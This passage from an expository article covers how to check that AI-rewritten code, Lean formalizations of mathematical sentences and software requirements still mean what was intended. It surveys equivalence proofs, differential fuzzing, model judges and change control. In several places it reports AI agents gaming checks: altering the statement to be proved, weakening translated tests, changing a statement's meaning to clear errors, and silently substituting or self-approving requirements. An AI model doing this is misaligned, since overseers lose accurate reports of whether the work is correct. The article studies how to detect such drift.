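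Trivet proved all 74 valid rewrites in a test set correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones, leaving one unresolved. On 30 valid rewrites with fixed number sizes and no loops, Alive2 confirmed 20 and timed out on the other 10. Trivet rejects any proof in which the model has altered the two functions or the statement it had to prove. Otherwise the model could replace the problem with an easier one and return a valid proof of that.

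### How to compare loops

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives an example of an error that a limited check of loops can miss. The original C function computes n(2n − 1). A language model translated it into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, as a loop that adds the first n odd numbers, which gives n². Both versions return 0 when n is 0 and 1 when n is 1, but when n is 3, the original returns 15 and the translation returns 9. A check that covered only one round of the loop would find no difference.

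A checker can cover every number of rounds by looking for a relation between the two programs that each round preserves. Suppose both programs below run for n rounds, and the rewrite replaces a multiplication with an addition.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Start | i = 0, s = 0 | i = 0, t = 0, k = 0 |
| Each round | add 3 × i to s, then add 1 to i | add k to t, then add 3 to k and 1 to i |
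| Result | s | t |

The relation is that s = t and k = 3 × i. It holds at the start, when all four variables are 0. If it holds before a round, the original adds 3 × i to s and the rewrite adds the same amount to t, so s and t stay equal. Then i rises by 1 and k by 3, so k is still 3 × i. The results therefore match after any number of rounds, even if the totals overflow and wrap around.

The argument doesn't require working out what the loop computes, which is often the hardest part of verifying a single program. Nick Benton published a logic for proofs of this kind in 2004. Another method is to build a *product program*, a single program that contains the variables of both versions and runs their rounds side by side. An ordinary verification tool can then try to prove that s and t are equal at the end.

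Matching up the rounds of the two loops is the difficult part. If the rewritten loop handles two items per round, the checker has to pair each new round with two original rounds. If the agent replaces the loop with the formula 3n(n − 1) / 2, there are no new rounds to pair, so somebody has to prove that the loop computes this formula. The formula may also overflow where the loop does not, because it multiplies before it divides.

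In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) used side-by-side reasoning to check whole programs that a language model had translated from C into Rust. Their tool, R2C2, first compiles both versions into LLVM's intermediate language so it can compare them in the same terms. The two versions may still lay out their data differently. For example, a C program might store numbers in a plain block of memory, while the Rust version uses a structure that also records the length. R2C2 treats both as the same list. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same list and shows, step by step, that they end with the same result.

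In R2C2, AI agents write the proofs and a proof checker called Rocq verifies them, so nobody has to trust the agents. With no limit on the number of rounds, R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct, found three that were wrong, and left 30 with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Each translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Proofs like these used to take specialists a great deal of work, but a team can now reasonably ask for one when an agent rewrites a small but important function. The guarantee still depends on the researchers' formal definition of LLVM's language, and the programs in the main test came from a benchmark suite rather than a large working system.

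### Running both versions on the same inputs

Solvers and proof checkers need a precise model of everything the program uses, including files, networks and libraries. Many programs have no such model. A simpler method is *differential testing*, which runs the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and compares the results. *Differential fuzzing* generates the inputs automatically, often thousands of them.

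Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, stress that passing tests does not establish equivalence. If two versions differ on a share e of the inputs, n independent random tests will all miss the difference with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For example, if the versions differ on one input in 1,000, then 2,000 tests have about a 13.5 percent chance of missing the difference. Reducing that chance below 1 percent takes about 4,600 tests.

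The formula assumes that the tests come from the same range of inputs as e. Among all pairs with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the original midpoint overflows on about half, so ten random pairs from the full range would almost certainly reveal the problem, while a million tests on short lists would not. But if a rewrite behaves differently only when a 32-bit customer number equals one particular value, two thousand random tests have less than a one in two million chance of finding the difference. Many fuzzers therefore also track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts.

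*Kaizen* (2026) varies the program as well as the inputs. It changes the original code in ways that don't affect its behavior and has a language model translate each variant. The translations should then all behave the same way. If one behaves differently, the model has probably been misled by the wording of the code.

### How often AI rewrites change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, tested whether code rewritten by language models behaves like the original. They asked six models to simplify each of 364 short Python programs and functions and, separately, to make each one faster, which gave 4,368 rewrites. They told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. After removing cases that timed out or did not compile, the researchers compared the remaining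 3,538 rewrites with the originals, using 2,000 generated inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program.

About 26 percent of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The rate for individual models ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral. Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up, although simplifying usually requires smaller changes. The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22 percent. The set with about 21 tests per program missed about the same share as the set with three.

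The true rates among the rewrites tested could be higher, since fuzzing misses some differences. But the models are old by the standards of late 2026. They had only one attempt and couldn't run the code, while current agents can test their own work.

Wang and colleagues gave six 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 60 tasks in which the agent had to make existing code faster without changing its visible behaviour. Of 1,080 attempts, 774 (72 percent) passed every hidden comparison with the original code. The pass rate was 86.5 percent when the agent kept the same programming language and 57 percent when it had to switch, falling to 32.6 percent for packages of code with a median of 1,420 lines.

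A direct comparison with Dristi and Dwyer would be unfair, because the newer agents' tasks are harder and the checks are different. The newer agents also made smaller mistakes than the failure rate might suggest. One rewrite of a Python package for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks and broke only some obscure rules, which a user might not notice for months. A rewrite can also pass every check and still be wrong. The median task had 57 checks, and if their inputs were chosen at random, a rewrite that was wrong on 1 percent of inputs would pass all of them 56 percent of the time. The real risk is probably lower, because some of the checks were designed to test boundary cases.

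The agents that Feng and colleagues tested often reproduced the structure of a program without its behaviour. The best standard agent scored 0.676 out of 1, while a version known to be faithful scored 0.980. The researchers gave one agent a procedure for repeatedly running the original and its own version side by side and investigating any differences. Its score rose from 0.649 to 0.723. The agent already had access to the original code without this procedure, so at least part of the problem was that it had not compared the two systematically.

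*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) examines why rewritten Java code failed its tests. The most common cause, at 24.3 percent, was that the model had misunderstood or invented something about the surrounding code. Inconsistent renaming accounted for 15.3 percent, unrequested new functions or variables for 13.7 percent, and neglected edge cases for only 9 percent. These results are for an older model. They also cover only failures that the tests caught, so they probably understate the share of neglected edge cases.

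### Testing the check

A translation can pass its developers' equivalence checks and still be faulty. Hassnain studied eleven systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, each with its own method of deciding whether a translation was correct. Hassnain ran the released translations against the original C on new inputs and ignored any difference that arose only where the C had undefined behaviour. All eleven systems had released faulty translations, with 160 separate defects in total. The systems' own checks had approved 86 of the faulty translations.

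For 81 of those 86, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the defect. One translation of `tail`, a standard command that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when the user asked for the last three bytes. In another case, a test printed a failure message but still signaled success, and the system read only the signal.

A system called VERT used a model checker, a tool that can cover every input within set limits. The checker was supposed to confirm a statement that the original and rewritten programs gave equal results, but it never reached that statement in any of the 90 recorded passes. A report of "no violation found" is accurate in such a case, even though the tool has not compared the programs. Because this can happen even with a method that looks much more rigorous than testing, a judge should confirm that a formal check rejects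 a rewrite known to be wrong.

*Mutation analysis* does this systematically. The tester plants small errors in a correct version, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many the check detects. The share it misses estimates its false approval rate, at least for errors of that kind. When Hassnain applied the method to his own tests, they caught between 20 and 91 percent of planted errors, depending on the system, so the 160 defects are probably an undercount. Of 34 translation systems in his survey, only one had a check that had been tested this way.

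Agents can also weaken a check by rewriting it. When a team moves a program to a new language, the same agent may translate both the code and its tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined how well Claude Code, Codex and Cursor translated tests from C++ to Rust. On average, the new tests caught about as many planted errors as the old ones, but they caught fewer in 55 percent of projects and covered fewer edge cases 58 percent of the time. A program can then pass its translated tests because the agent dropped the same exception from both the code and the test. Running the original program alongside the new one avoids this, since the expected results come from code the agent has not touched.

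## How can a formal statement be checked against the sentence it came from?

A tool can check an English sentence only through a formal translation, and someone must first judge whether that translation means the same as the sentence. Mathematics is a good place to study this problem because mathematicians write unusually precise sentences and a computer can check much about the translations.

Lean, the proof checker used in Trivet, is a *proof assistant*. Its guarantee covers only the theorem written in Lean's own language, because the textbook sentence is not part of Lean's input. Researchers call the automatic translation of such sentences into formal statements *autoformalization*.

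A large share of well-formed formal statements can differ in meaning from the sentences they came from. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again, but an agent can remove an error by changing what the statement means. Across several versions of the agent, this feedback raised the share of well-formed statements by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points were statements that the judges rejected.

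### One theorem and two mistranslations

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" as an example. On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. The table puts the paper's three Lean versions of the sentence into words, for a set K and a function f.

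| Version | Conditions | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes |
| B | K is compact, and f is continuous on K | Same as A | No, because an empty K contains no x |
| C | Same as A | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, but trivially |

All three are well formed. In A, a single x has to work for every y, so f(x) is the maximum. In C, x can depend on y, and choosing x = y always works. C's conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no maximum. A system that keeps whatever it can prove would therefore keep C.

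B follows the English most closely, since the sentence leaves out the condition that K is nonempty. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it. A judge who treated every addition as a change in meaning would reject A and accept B.

A formal term can also have an unexpected definition. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' test was about a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Such a set has to contain the identity matrix. The agent's translation looks the same, but Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity, which makes the formal statement false. Two model judges gave the translation 10 and 6 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

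### Translating the statement back

In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original sentence translates the formal statement into English, and a judge compares that translation with the original. The judge does not need to know how to read Lean.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Theo, in which two different models each check the Lean code against the sentence twice, once blind through a back-translation and once directly. Before these checks, a tool deletes the comments from the code, because the agent that wrote it may have explained its intent there. Another agent then reviews every reported discrepancy, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

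Translating a formal statement back into English is a better check when the translator cannot see the original sentence, because a model that sees it can repeat it instead of reading the code. One of the checks described in *AIProver* (2026) carries this risk, since the judge receives both the Lean theorem and the original sentence before it puts the theorem into English.

Back-translation should work well on version C, which comes back as "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)" and hardly resembles a theorem about maximums. It fails on B, which is false, because a fair English version of B is "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", and this matches the original word for word. The matrix statement would probably pass too, because most translators would write "inverse" for Mathlib's inverse.

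### Comparing part by part

A judge can instead list the conditions and conclusions and look for each one in the formal statement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, do this for single steps of a proof. A model scores each condition and each part of the conclusion from 0 to 1, according to how well the formal statement preserves it. If P is the average for the conditions, C the average for the conclusion and H an overall mark, the faithfulness score is

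√(P × C) × H.

Suppose a judge applying this to version B lists three conditions: K is compact, K is not empty and f is continuous. Version B keeps two of them, so P is 2/3. If C and H are both 1, the score is about 0.82. If the theorem had ten conditions and the formal version left out one, the score would be 0.95, even though one missing condition can make a theorem false. The overall mark is meant to catch some severe faults, such as a reversed implication. The system can also send a statement back because of a low score on one critical component.

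Some of the conditions a formal statement needs appear elsewhere in the source text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a vector space V from a linear algebra textbook. Earlier pages establish that the scalars may be real or complex numbers. The Lean translation in ProofNet, a well-known benchmark, covered only complex numbers, and it was the official reference translation until other experts corrected it.

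In the FaithAlign benchmark, the judge receives the surrounding definitions and links each phrase in the source to the matching Lean code, then labels each link faithful or unfaithful. A link can also contain only a source phrase, if the translation omits it, or only Lean code, if the translation adds it.

### Testing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh's own method tests a statement by its logical connections. It uses *probes*, which are other mathematical statements with a known relation to the original sentence. Some should follow from it, others should be enough to prove it, and others should not follow. The method has four steps:

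1. A model writes probes from the English sentence.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the system discards any that are not well formed.
3. Lean gets 30 seconds per question to settle whether the candidate implies a probe, or a probe implies the candidate.
4. The system compares the results with the predicted ones. The score is the weighted share that match. A candidate passes at 0.93 or above and fails below 0.78, and a person reviews anything in between.

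Both directions are necessary because a candidate that is too strong still implies everything the original implies, and one that is too weak still follows from everything that proves the original. To make the probes more useful, a program also alters the sentence in a known way, for example by swapping "for every" and "there is", and the model looks for probes that tell the altered sentence from the original.

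Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements. Their four classes of drift include swapped quantifiers, missing hypotheses and changes of type. A change of type can matter a great deal, since in Lean 3 − 5 is 0 if both numbers are natural numbers. The probes caught 89.6 percent of drifted statements, with false alarms on 3.0 percent of faithful ones. At the same false alarm rate, a model judge caught 63.3 percent and back-translation caught 58.9 percent. The probes did best on swapped quantifiers, catching 94 percent, and worst on type changes, catching 66 percent.

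These figures come from a two-author workshop paper whose breakdown of the benchmark adds up to 2,132 pairs, 51 short of the stated total. The test also favors the method, because the drifted statements contain the same classes of mechanical change that the probes target. A second set of 384 translations written by a model provides better evidence. On that set, the method's agreement with expert labels was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model judges scored 0.58, and the two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

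In one of the paper's examples, the method missed an error it should have caught. The original sentence states that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, which means roughly that if only the neutral element maps to the neutral element, no two elements share an image. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. This made the statement false, although Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change as a difference in convention that no probe could detect. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers to their sums sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

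### Why every theorem is equivalent to every other

There is a deeper problem with the paper's definition of faithfulness. It starts from the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of the sentence, each with a probability. A candidate F is ε-faithful if, for an accepted translation I drawn at random,

Pr[the library proves F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.05, F must be provably equivalent to accepted translations that together carry at least 95 percent of the probability. This handles ambiguity sensibly, much like comparing a restatement with each reasonable reading of the approved text, but requiring provable equivalence is a problem.

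Any two theorems proved in the library, P and Q, are provably equivalent, whatever they are about. To prove "if P, then Q", a prover can ignore P and give the proof of Q, and the other direction works the same way. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational".

Versions A and C are both theorems, so Lean can prove A ↔ C. The definition therefore counts C as a perfectly faithful translation, although Mohammad and Sheikh rightly use C as an example of an unfaithful one. The definition does exclude B, because B is false and A is true, but it cannot distinguish between true statements that have different meanings.

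This difficulty doesn't arise with the archiving rules because their results vary from record to record, so two rules with different meanings will give different results for at least one possible record. No such case can distinguish two theorems, because each theorem holds in every case.

Probes have the same problem, because with unlimited time Lean would find that A and C imply exactly the same probes and follow from exactly the same ones. The paper's theorem about detecting drift assumes that some probes distinguish the two statements and that Lean can settle them, but no such probe exists when both statements are true.

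### How a limit on the proof helps, and what it costs

The method works in practice because Lean has only 30 seconds to find a proof. For example, the probe "every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound" follows from A in a line or two, since the maximum is an upper bound. C doesn't help prove it, so Lean has to start from scratch and may run out of time. But if the library already contains the probe or something close to it, Lean can finish quickly without using C, and C passes anyway.

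The time limit also causes false rejections. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that Lean fails to settle about 7 percent of probes that it could have settled within the limit, and they trace 63 percent of the method's false alarms to unsettled probes. The verdict also depends on the prover, because a faster one would settle more of the true implications but also find more of the proofs that ignore the candidate.

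BEq compares a candidate formal statement with a trusted reference translation. It uses Lean to try to prove each statement from the other with a restricted set of proof steps. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced a version called BEq+ and warned that facts from the library can make unrelated theorems count as equivalent. *ProofBridge* (2025) permits different proof steps, so it accepts some pairs that BEq does not, such as theorems that differ only in their auxiliary variables. *ITPEval* (2026) points out that failing to find a proof in a restricted search does not show that the statements differ.

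Li and colleagues tested BEq+ on a benchmark of pairs labelled by people, with some labels corrected. It accepted 10 of the 934 non-equivalent pairs and missed 141 of the 369 equivalent ones. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, it accepted 54, including all 18 in which the candidate made an extra claim that was easy to prove.

Their alternative restricts the steps allowed in the finished proof, but not how the proof is found. The proof must turn each statement into the other using only permitted steps: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, changing variables, or weakening the statement in certain ways. A program checks the proof and rejects it if it doesn't rely on the starting statement. The idea is close to Carnap's, in that the structure of the two statements matters as well as their truth.

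GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, was asked to prove 511 pairs equivalent, 104 of which were not. Under two of the four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of those 104. The program accepted none of the 104, and under the best prompt it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs. The rejections are limited evidence of the program's accuracy, because reviewers had reclassified most of the 104 as non-equivalent after the study's own programs failed to accept them, so the program was almost bound to reject them again. The evidence is better for a related program that searches for proofs without a language model. It accepted none of the 832 pairs originally labelled as different, while BEq+ accepted eight.

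All these comparisons require a reference that is faithful to the original sentence. A candidate limited to complex numbers would have matched ProofNet's faulty reference. A newly written sentence usually has no reference, and if someone writes one, it too must be checked against the sentence.

Definitions are easier to test this way. When a research paper needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, Theo writes a formal definition and tries to prove well-known facts about it, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare to unit tests in software. For the matrix inverse, a natural test is that a matrix times its inverse gives the identity. Under Mathlib's definition this is false for the zero matrix, so no prover can prove it without an extra condition. A stronger prover makes these tests more reliable, because it is less likely to fail on a fact that is true but hard to prove. But a definition can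 pass every test and still be wrong about something the tests don't cover.

### How often the judges agree with people

Several groups have compared model judges with human labels.

| Judge | Test | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that must both accept (Zhang and colleagues) | 59 textbook statements | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Xu and colleagues) | ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics | 88.7% |
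| Same judge (Xu and colleagues) | miniF2F, mostly competition problems | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Patel and colleagues) | MA-Align, graduate-level definitions | 86% |
| Same judge (Patel and colleagues) | MA-Align, graduate-level theorems, examples and exercises | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Feng and colleagues) | FaithAlign, 460 items | 93.1%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in their share of faulty statements. For example, CriticLean, a judge trained for this task, agreed with the labels on 83 and 86 percent of items in two earlier benchmarks, but on only 75 percent of the 200 items in MA-Align, a set of graduate-level statements from Patel, Arias and colleagues' *MathAtlas* (2026).

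In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) report that their judge agreed with people 88.7 percent of the time on ProofNet but accepted 72.1 percent of the unfaithful translations. The published rates imply that only about 12 percent of the translations were unfaithful, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 88 percent of the time. On miniF2F, the same judge accepted 2.1 percent of the unfaithful translations, so a judge that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

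In Zhang and colleagues' study, people confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the two models accepted, which supports the claim that an accepted statement is usually right. But six of the 59 translations were not well formed, so rejecting them took no judgement. People considered six of the remaining 53 unfaithful, and the models accepted two of those. Six cases are too few to reliably estimate how often the models accept unfaithful translations. The human judgements are also uncertain, since pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91 percent of cases.

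Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Two independent judges that each missed a fifth of the errors would together miss only one in 25. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7 percent of what GPT-5.2 accepted. Xu and colleagues found that a check for missing claims overlooked 92 percent of the unfaithful outputs that their statement-by-statement check had missed. Theo's blind and direct checks give the models different tasks, which may make their errors less alike. Its results don't show how well the judge would do alone, because experts also hand-checked the final statements for the seven research papers that Theo translated.

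Theo deliberately departed from one of those papers by leaving out a claim that the paper supported only with a plot and adding a condition without which two of the results were false. Both changes are drift, though a mathematician might well approve them. Theo discloses both, so readers can decide whether to accept them.

FaithAlign also tests whether a judge can find the defects, using 4,982 expert-labelled links between phrases. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at this task, located every defect in only 34.3 percent of the faulty items, and in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more defects. Its overall verdict was still usually right, because one defect is enough to reject a statement. If an agent repairs only the defects the judge reports, the next version will often still be wrong, so the judge has to check the whole statement again.

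The same model, GPT-6 Astra, was poor at detecting ambiguity. The researchers removed the surrounding text from some items, which left 85 of them with both a faithful and an unfaithful reading. The model identified only 28.2 percent of these as undecidable. When the researchers restored the text in two versions, one for each reading, it judged both correctly 96.9 percent of the time. It can apply either reading, but it often picks one without detecting the other. A system that needs the verdict "same on some readings" should therefore prompt for the possible readings first.

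Finally, a judge's rejections become less informative as the translations improve. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the judge's false approval rate and f its false rejection rate. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge misses 10 percent of wrong translations and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, and 30 percent of all translations are wrong, then 79 percent of its rejections are real errors. If only 1 percent of translations are wrong, the figure falls to 8 percent. The share was also low when GPT-5.2 judged translations by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only four real translation errors among them. The review was not fully independent, since Claude Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work. The same review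 procedure had also missed about one error in six on cases with human labels. Even so, anyone who investigates such rejections will mostly find faithful statements, and a team that switches to a better translator should measure its judge again.

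## How do engineers check that a requirement still says what was agreed?

What a requirement for a lift or a database means depends on what particular people want, so engineers separate two checks. *Verification* is checking whether a product meets its specification. *Validation* is checking whether the specification, and the product built from it, are what the customers and users wanted. The software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

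If a company wants a record's age counted from its last change but the specification counts it from its creation, a program can pass every test and still archive the wrong records. Verification cannot catch this error, because it only checks the program against the specification. Only validation can, because it checks the specification against what the company meant. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

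### How a requirement depends on facts about the world

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that requirements are about the world outside the computer. The customer for a lift wants the car to come when someone presses a button. The control software cannot move the car directly, but it can switch a motor and read sensors. Jackson uses "specification" for a description of only what happens at this boundary between the computer and the machinery.

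In *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, also from 1997, Jackson and Pamela Zave write the relation as

S, K ⊢ R.

The formula S, K ⊢ R means that the requirement (R) follows logically from the specification (S) together with what people know about the environment (K). Zave sums up the paper's message by saying that only the environment matters for requirements.

Jackson's lift has a sensor at each floor that comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level. After the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. Suppose the requirement, R, is that the car stops within half an inch of the floor. The table compares two specifications and a change in the machinery.

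| When the software switches the motor off | How far the car then rises | Where it stops | Is R met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the sensor comes on | 8 inches | 0.25 inches below the floor | yes |
| After the car has risen another 0.25 inches | 8 inches | level with the floor | yes |
| As soon as the sensor comes on | 12 inches, after a change of motor | 3.75 inches above the floor | no |

The first two specifications switch the motor off at different moments, so they are not equivalent and neither refines the other. Both are acceptable because they satisfy R. In the last row, the first specification is unchanged, but K has changed and passengers can now trip.

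The archiving rule depends on facts in the same way. Suppose R is that no record under legal hold goes into the archive, and S is that the agent skips every record with a ticked "hold" box. This works only if the company's lawyers tick the box as soon as a hold begins. An agent that checks the lawyers' own list follows a different S, which is just as good if the list is complete. But if the lawyers move to a new system and stop ticking the box, an agent following the original S will archive held records.

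The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed because it reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the launcher veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, after both of its inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's motion, failed at the same time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, which produced a value too large for the software to handle.

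A judge therefore needs K in writing and someone who can tell whether it is true. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, concludes that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the field. A language model may process every word of the archiving rule correctly without having information about when the lawyers tick the box. S and K must also be consistent, because anything, including R, follows from a contradiction.

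Some requirements are impossible for any software to meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or who got out, so no specification can satisfy this requirement. An agent given such a requirement may quietly replace it with one it can meet, such as cancelling all requests when the car is empty. That may be a sensible substitute, but the customer has to approve it.

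Engineers also need to fix what the words in R refer to in the world. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether a flight can have two legs on different planes. Engineers record the answers in *designations*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* describes as informal explanations of what basic formal terms refer to in the environment. A designation of "legal hold" would specify whether a freeze by the company's own lawyers counts. If the designation is part of the approved text, a later redefinition will show up as a change.

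### Baselines, links and change control

A *baseline* is a version of the requirements or design that the responsible people have formally agreed on and that can only be changed formally. It gives anyone checking a restated requirement a fixed version to compare it with. Without a baseline, the obvious comparison is with the previous version, which may already differ from what was agreed.

A *traceability link* records that one item depends on another. For example, links could connect the requirement about legal holds to the fact about the lawyers' tick box, the rule that uses it, the code that applies the rule and the test of that code. If the lawyers change their system, an engineer can follow the links to find the items to recheck. The links don't show whether those items still mean the right thing, and they will be missing for any fact the team didn't write down because it seemed obvious.

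*Change control* is the procedure for altering a baseline. Someone proposes a change in writing, an engineer works out what it affects, and a person with authority accepts or rejects it. If that person accepts it, the team issues a new baseline and keeps the old one. An AI agent can do the first two steps, but if it can also approve its own change, the baseline no longer protects people from changes they didn't agree to.

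### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) lists 113 dead and 186 injured, and a later court ruling gives the death toll as 114. The builders had changed how the walkways hung from the roof.

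The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the approved design, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. A nut and washer under each beam held it up, so each connection between a beam and a rod carried the load of only one walkway.

The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one. The load on the roof stayed the same, but the upper walkway's connections now had to carry both walkways. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go to hold the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

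The investigators calculated what this did to a connection on the fourth floor:

| | Approved rods | Rods as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Minimum strength expected under the building code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated actual strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb on average |

The investigators estimated that no connection was carrying more than 21,400 pounds when the walkways fell, about half the new design load. They concluded that the approved rod arrangement would have held the crowd that evening, so a judge who insisted on it would probably have prevented the collapse that evening. But the approved connections had only about 60 percent of the strength expected under the code. Checking a restatement against the approved text cannot reveal this kind of error, because the error is in the approved text.

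The change passed several checks. The fabricator's drawings, dated January and February 1979, carry stamps indicating that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had reviewed them. Rechtien writes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the new rods and vouched for them without confirming that they were safe. Neither he nor Jack Gillum, the engineer whose seal was on the plans, reviewed the new drawings. The engineering firm's policy called for a detailed check of such connections, but a technician checked only sizes and materials.

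Checking sizes and materials could not reveal the problem, because the danger came from how the parts were arranged. The new drawings even kept the original nuts and washers. Such a check is like judging a restatement by how many of its words match the original.

Comparing the building with the latest drawings would not have helped either, because the investigators found that the structure generally followed the fabricator's drawings. Similarly, a reviewer who compares code only with a revised plan cannot tell whether the revision changed what was agreed.

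The investigators also wanted the original calculations and any formal change orders for the walkways, but the mayor's office could not obtain them. According to the timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the engineers and the fabricator settled the change in early 1979 and later disputed what they had said by telephone. Proper change control would have required someone to recalculate the load on every affected connection before approving the new rods, and would have left a record of who did so.

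### When readers disagree without noticing

*Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes an earlier misunderstanding about the same connections. Duncan testified that he meant the fabricator to design them, but the fabricator took the connections on Duncan's drawings as already designed. Duncan's preliminary sketches had included some information about loads that was missing from the final drawings. Each side had a clear interpretation and saw no reason to ask.

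*Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Francis Chantree and colleagues, 2006) introduced the distinction between *nocuous*, or harmful, ambiguities and *innocuous* ones. An ambiguity is nocuous if different readers are likely to understand the text differently, and innocuous if nearly everyone chooses the same reading. Nocuous ambiguity is most dangerous when no reader notices it, because a reader who sees two meanings can ask which one is right.

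For example, "archive invoices and customer records older than seven years" may or may not apply the age limit to invoices. Suppose ten people read the sentence separately, and seven apply the limit to both while three apply it only to customer records. The ambiguity is innocuous if the team requires 60 percent agreement, but nocuous if it requires 80 percent, because no reading reaches that threshold. A higher threshold flags more sentences, so it makes sense to set a higher one for instructions to delete files than for instructions about page layout.

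Chantree and colleagues collected phrases containing "and" or "or" from requirements documents and asked people how they understood each one. The researchers then tried to predict the answers with simple rules, based largely on which words tend to occur together. Many of the rules had high precision, meaning the predictions they made were usually right, and combining them covered many more cases. Hui Yang and colleagues (2011) studied pronouns in a similar way. Their system found most of the harmful ambiguities, but how much its precision improved depended on the threshold.

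This method is limited because it measures whether readers agree with each other, not whether they agree with the author. If nine out of ten readers choose one meaning and the person in charge intended the other, the method classifies the ambiguity as innocuous. Agreement among several language models would be even weaker evidence, since their errors tend to overlap.

### Finding changed requirements automatically

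*IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) tested methods of detecting drift in technical requirements, especially when caused by translation. One example changes "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" to "should respond within 50 microseconds", which weakens the obligation and makes the time limit a thousand times shorter.

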